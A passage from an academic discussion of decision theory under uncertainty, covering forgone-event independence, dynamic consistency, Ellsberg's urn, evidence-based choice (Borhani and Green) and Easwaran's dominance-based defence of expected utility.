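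The economist Mark Machina defends this dependence on forgone events. He thinks people who have borne a risk may reasonably have different preferences from people who never faced it, even if the risk came to nothing. Wakker defends forgone-event independence, replying that a possibility known not to have happened can no longer affect the results.

Machina's view is plausible when having faced a danger changes how someone feels about a result. It is less convincing for the urn, where the question is whether the ball is red or black. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have proposed rules that adjust beliefs so that the original plan stays optimal. In the example, these rules would give the two women different beliefs about the same urn, even though they have the same information. The woman who paid the $30 would exclude every mixture with fewer than 15 black balls, while the woman who didn't pay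 would keep those mixtures.

Sophisticated choosers keep forgone-event independence and give up dynamic consistency. They predict what they will do later and choose the best plan they will actually carry out. This avoids the certain loss of $1, but it leads them to refuse free information. Wakker imagines a doctor who says, a minute before opening a test result, that a positive result calls for an operation. The doctor then opens the envelope, finds a positive result and decides not to operate. A sophisticated doctor who foresaw this might leave the envelope closed.

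Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, defends such behaviour as a trade-off between information and commitment. Someone who expects to change their mind may reasonably give up some information to be better able to commit themselves. People make a similar commitment when they throw away their cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer that smokers have to live with their cravings, whereas people can revise how they reason about uncertainty once they notice what it leads to.

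One explanation of Ellsberg's choices is that they come from a habit that is useful elsewhere. People have good reason to avoid bets with unknown odds when the person offering the bet can rig the odds, and they apply the same caution to an urn that nobody has rigged. This would explain why the choices feel reasonable, but a chooser who really doesn't know the urn's mixture still has to decide how to bet, and the explanation doesn't provide a probability.

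### Starting from bodies of evidence

In Savage's theory, the chooser starts with a list of states and a result for every act in each state. Borhani and Green (2016), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice*, start instead with bodies of evidence, such as records of observations, and a set of alternatives, such as staying at home, carrying an umbrella or going out without one. A plan assigns an alternative to each body of evidence. Borhani and Green later construct states of the world from the evidence, and their theory does not use results.

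They then test plans with a consistency condition that resembles the sure-thing principle. Some plans that maximise expected utility violate this condition, and some plans that satisfy it would not maximise expected utility under any probabilities and utilities.

The two do coincide if the evidence comes from experimental learning. With repeated coin tosses, for example, each record extends exactly one shorter record. A plan for such a process satisfies the condition exactly when some probability and utility make it the best plan. In other structures, the same body of evidence can extend two different earlier ones, as when a court can hear two witnesses in either order.

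This weakens the argument from consistency for evidence in general, but it doesn't help the comparative rule with the coin, where the evidence grows toss by toss. Even for experiments, Borhani and Green prove that a suitable probability exists, but not that it is unique, so an observer who saw every choice might not be able to tell which prior the chooser was using.

### Building expected utility from dominance

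*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran, 2014) defends expected utility without requiring Savage's axioms. Easwaran starts with the principle that an act is better if it has a better result in every state. He then adds that an act becomes neither better nor worse if the results of equally probable states are exchanged, or if a gain in one set of states is combined with an equal loss in an equally probable set.

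An act might pay 3 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Moving 1.5 units from heads to tails gives an equally good act that pays 1.5 either way. The new act is better in both states than a certain payment of 1, so the original act is also better than that payment. By repeating such steps, Easwaran recovers every comparison that expected utility makes between acts with finite expected values. He can also compare some acts whose expected utility is infinite.

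He takes probabilities as given and justifies them with James Joyce's argument that, for any degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, some alternative is closer to the truth no matter what is true. But that argument applies to people who already have numerical degrees of belief in the hypotheses, which a likelihoodist may not have.

Easwaran discusses an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. If the chooser regards the colours as interchangeable, a bet that pays $2 on black is better than one that pays $1 on white. Otherwise, Easwaran's principles don't rank those two bets, although a $2 bet on either colour is still better than a $1 bet on the same colour. He doesn't choose between these two views of the colours. Treating them as interchangeable amounts to applying the principle of indifference.

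For someone who has likelihoods but no prior, Easwaran's principles support using expected losses under each hypothesis, because a simple hypothesis gives every outcome a probability. They don't justify averaging those losses over the hypotheses. To trade a loss under one hypothesis against a gain under another, the person must first judge the two hypotheses equally probable, which already fixes their odds.
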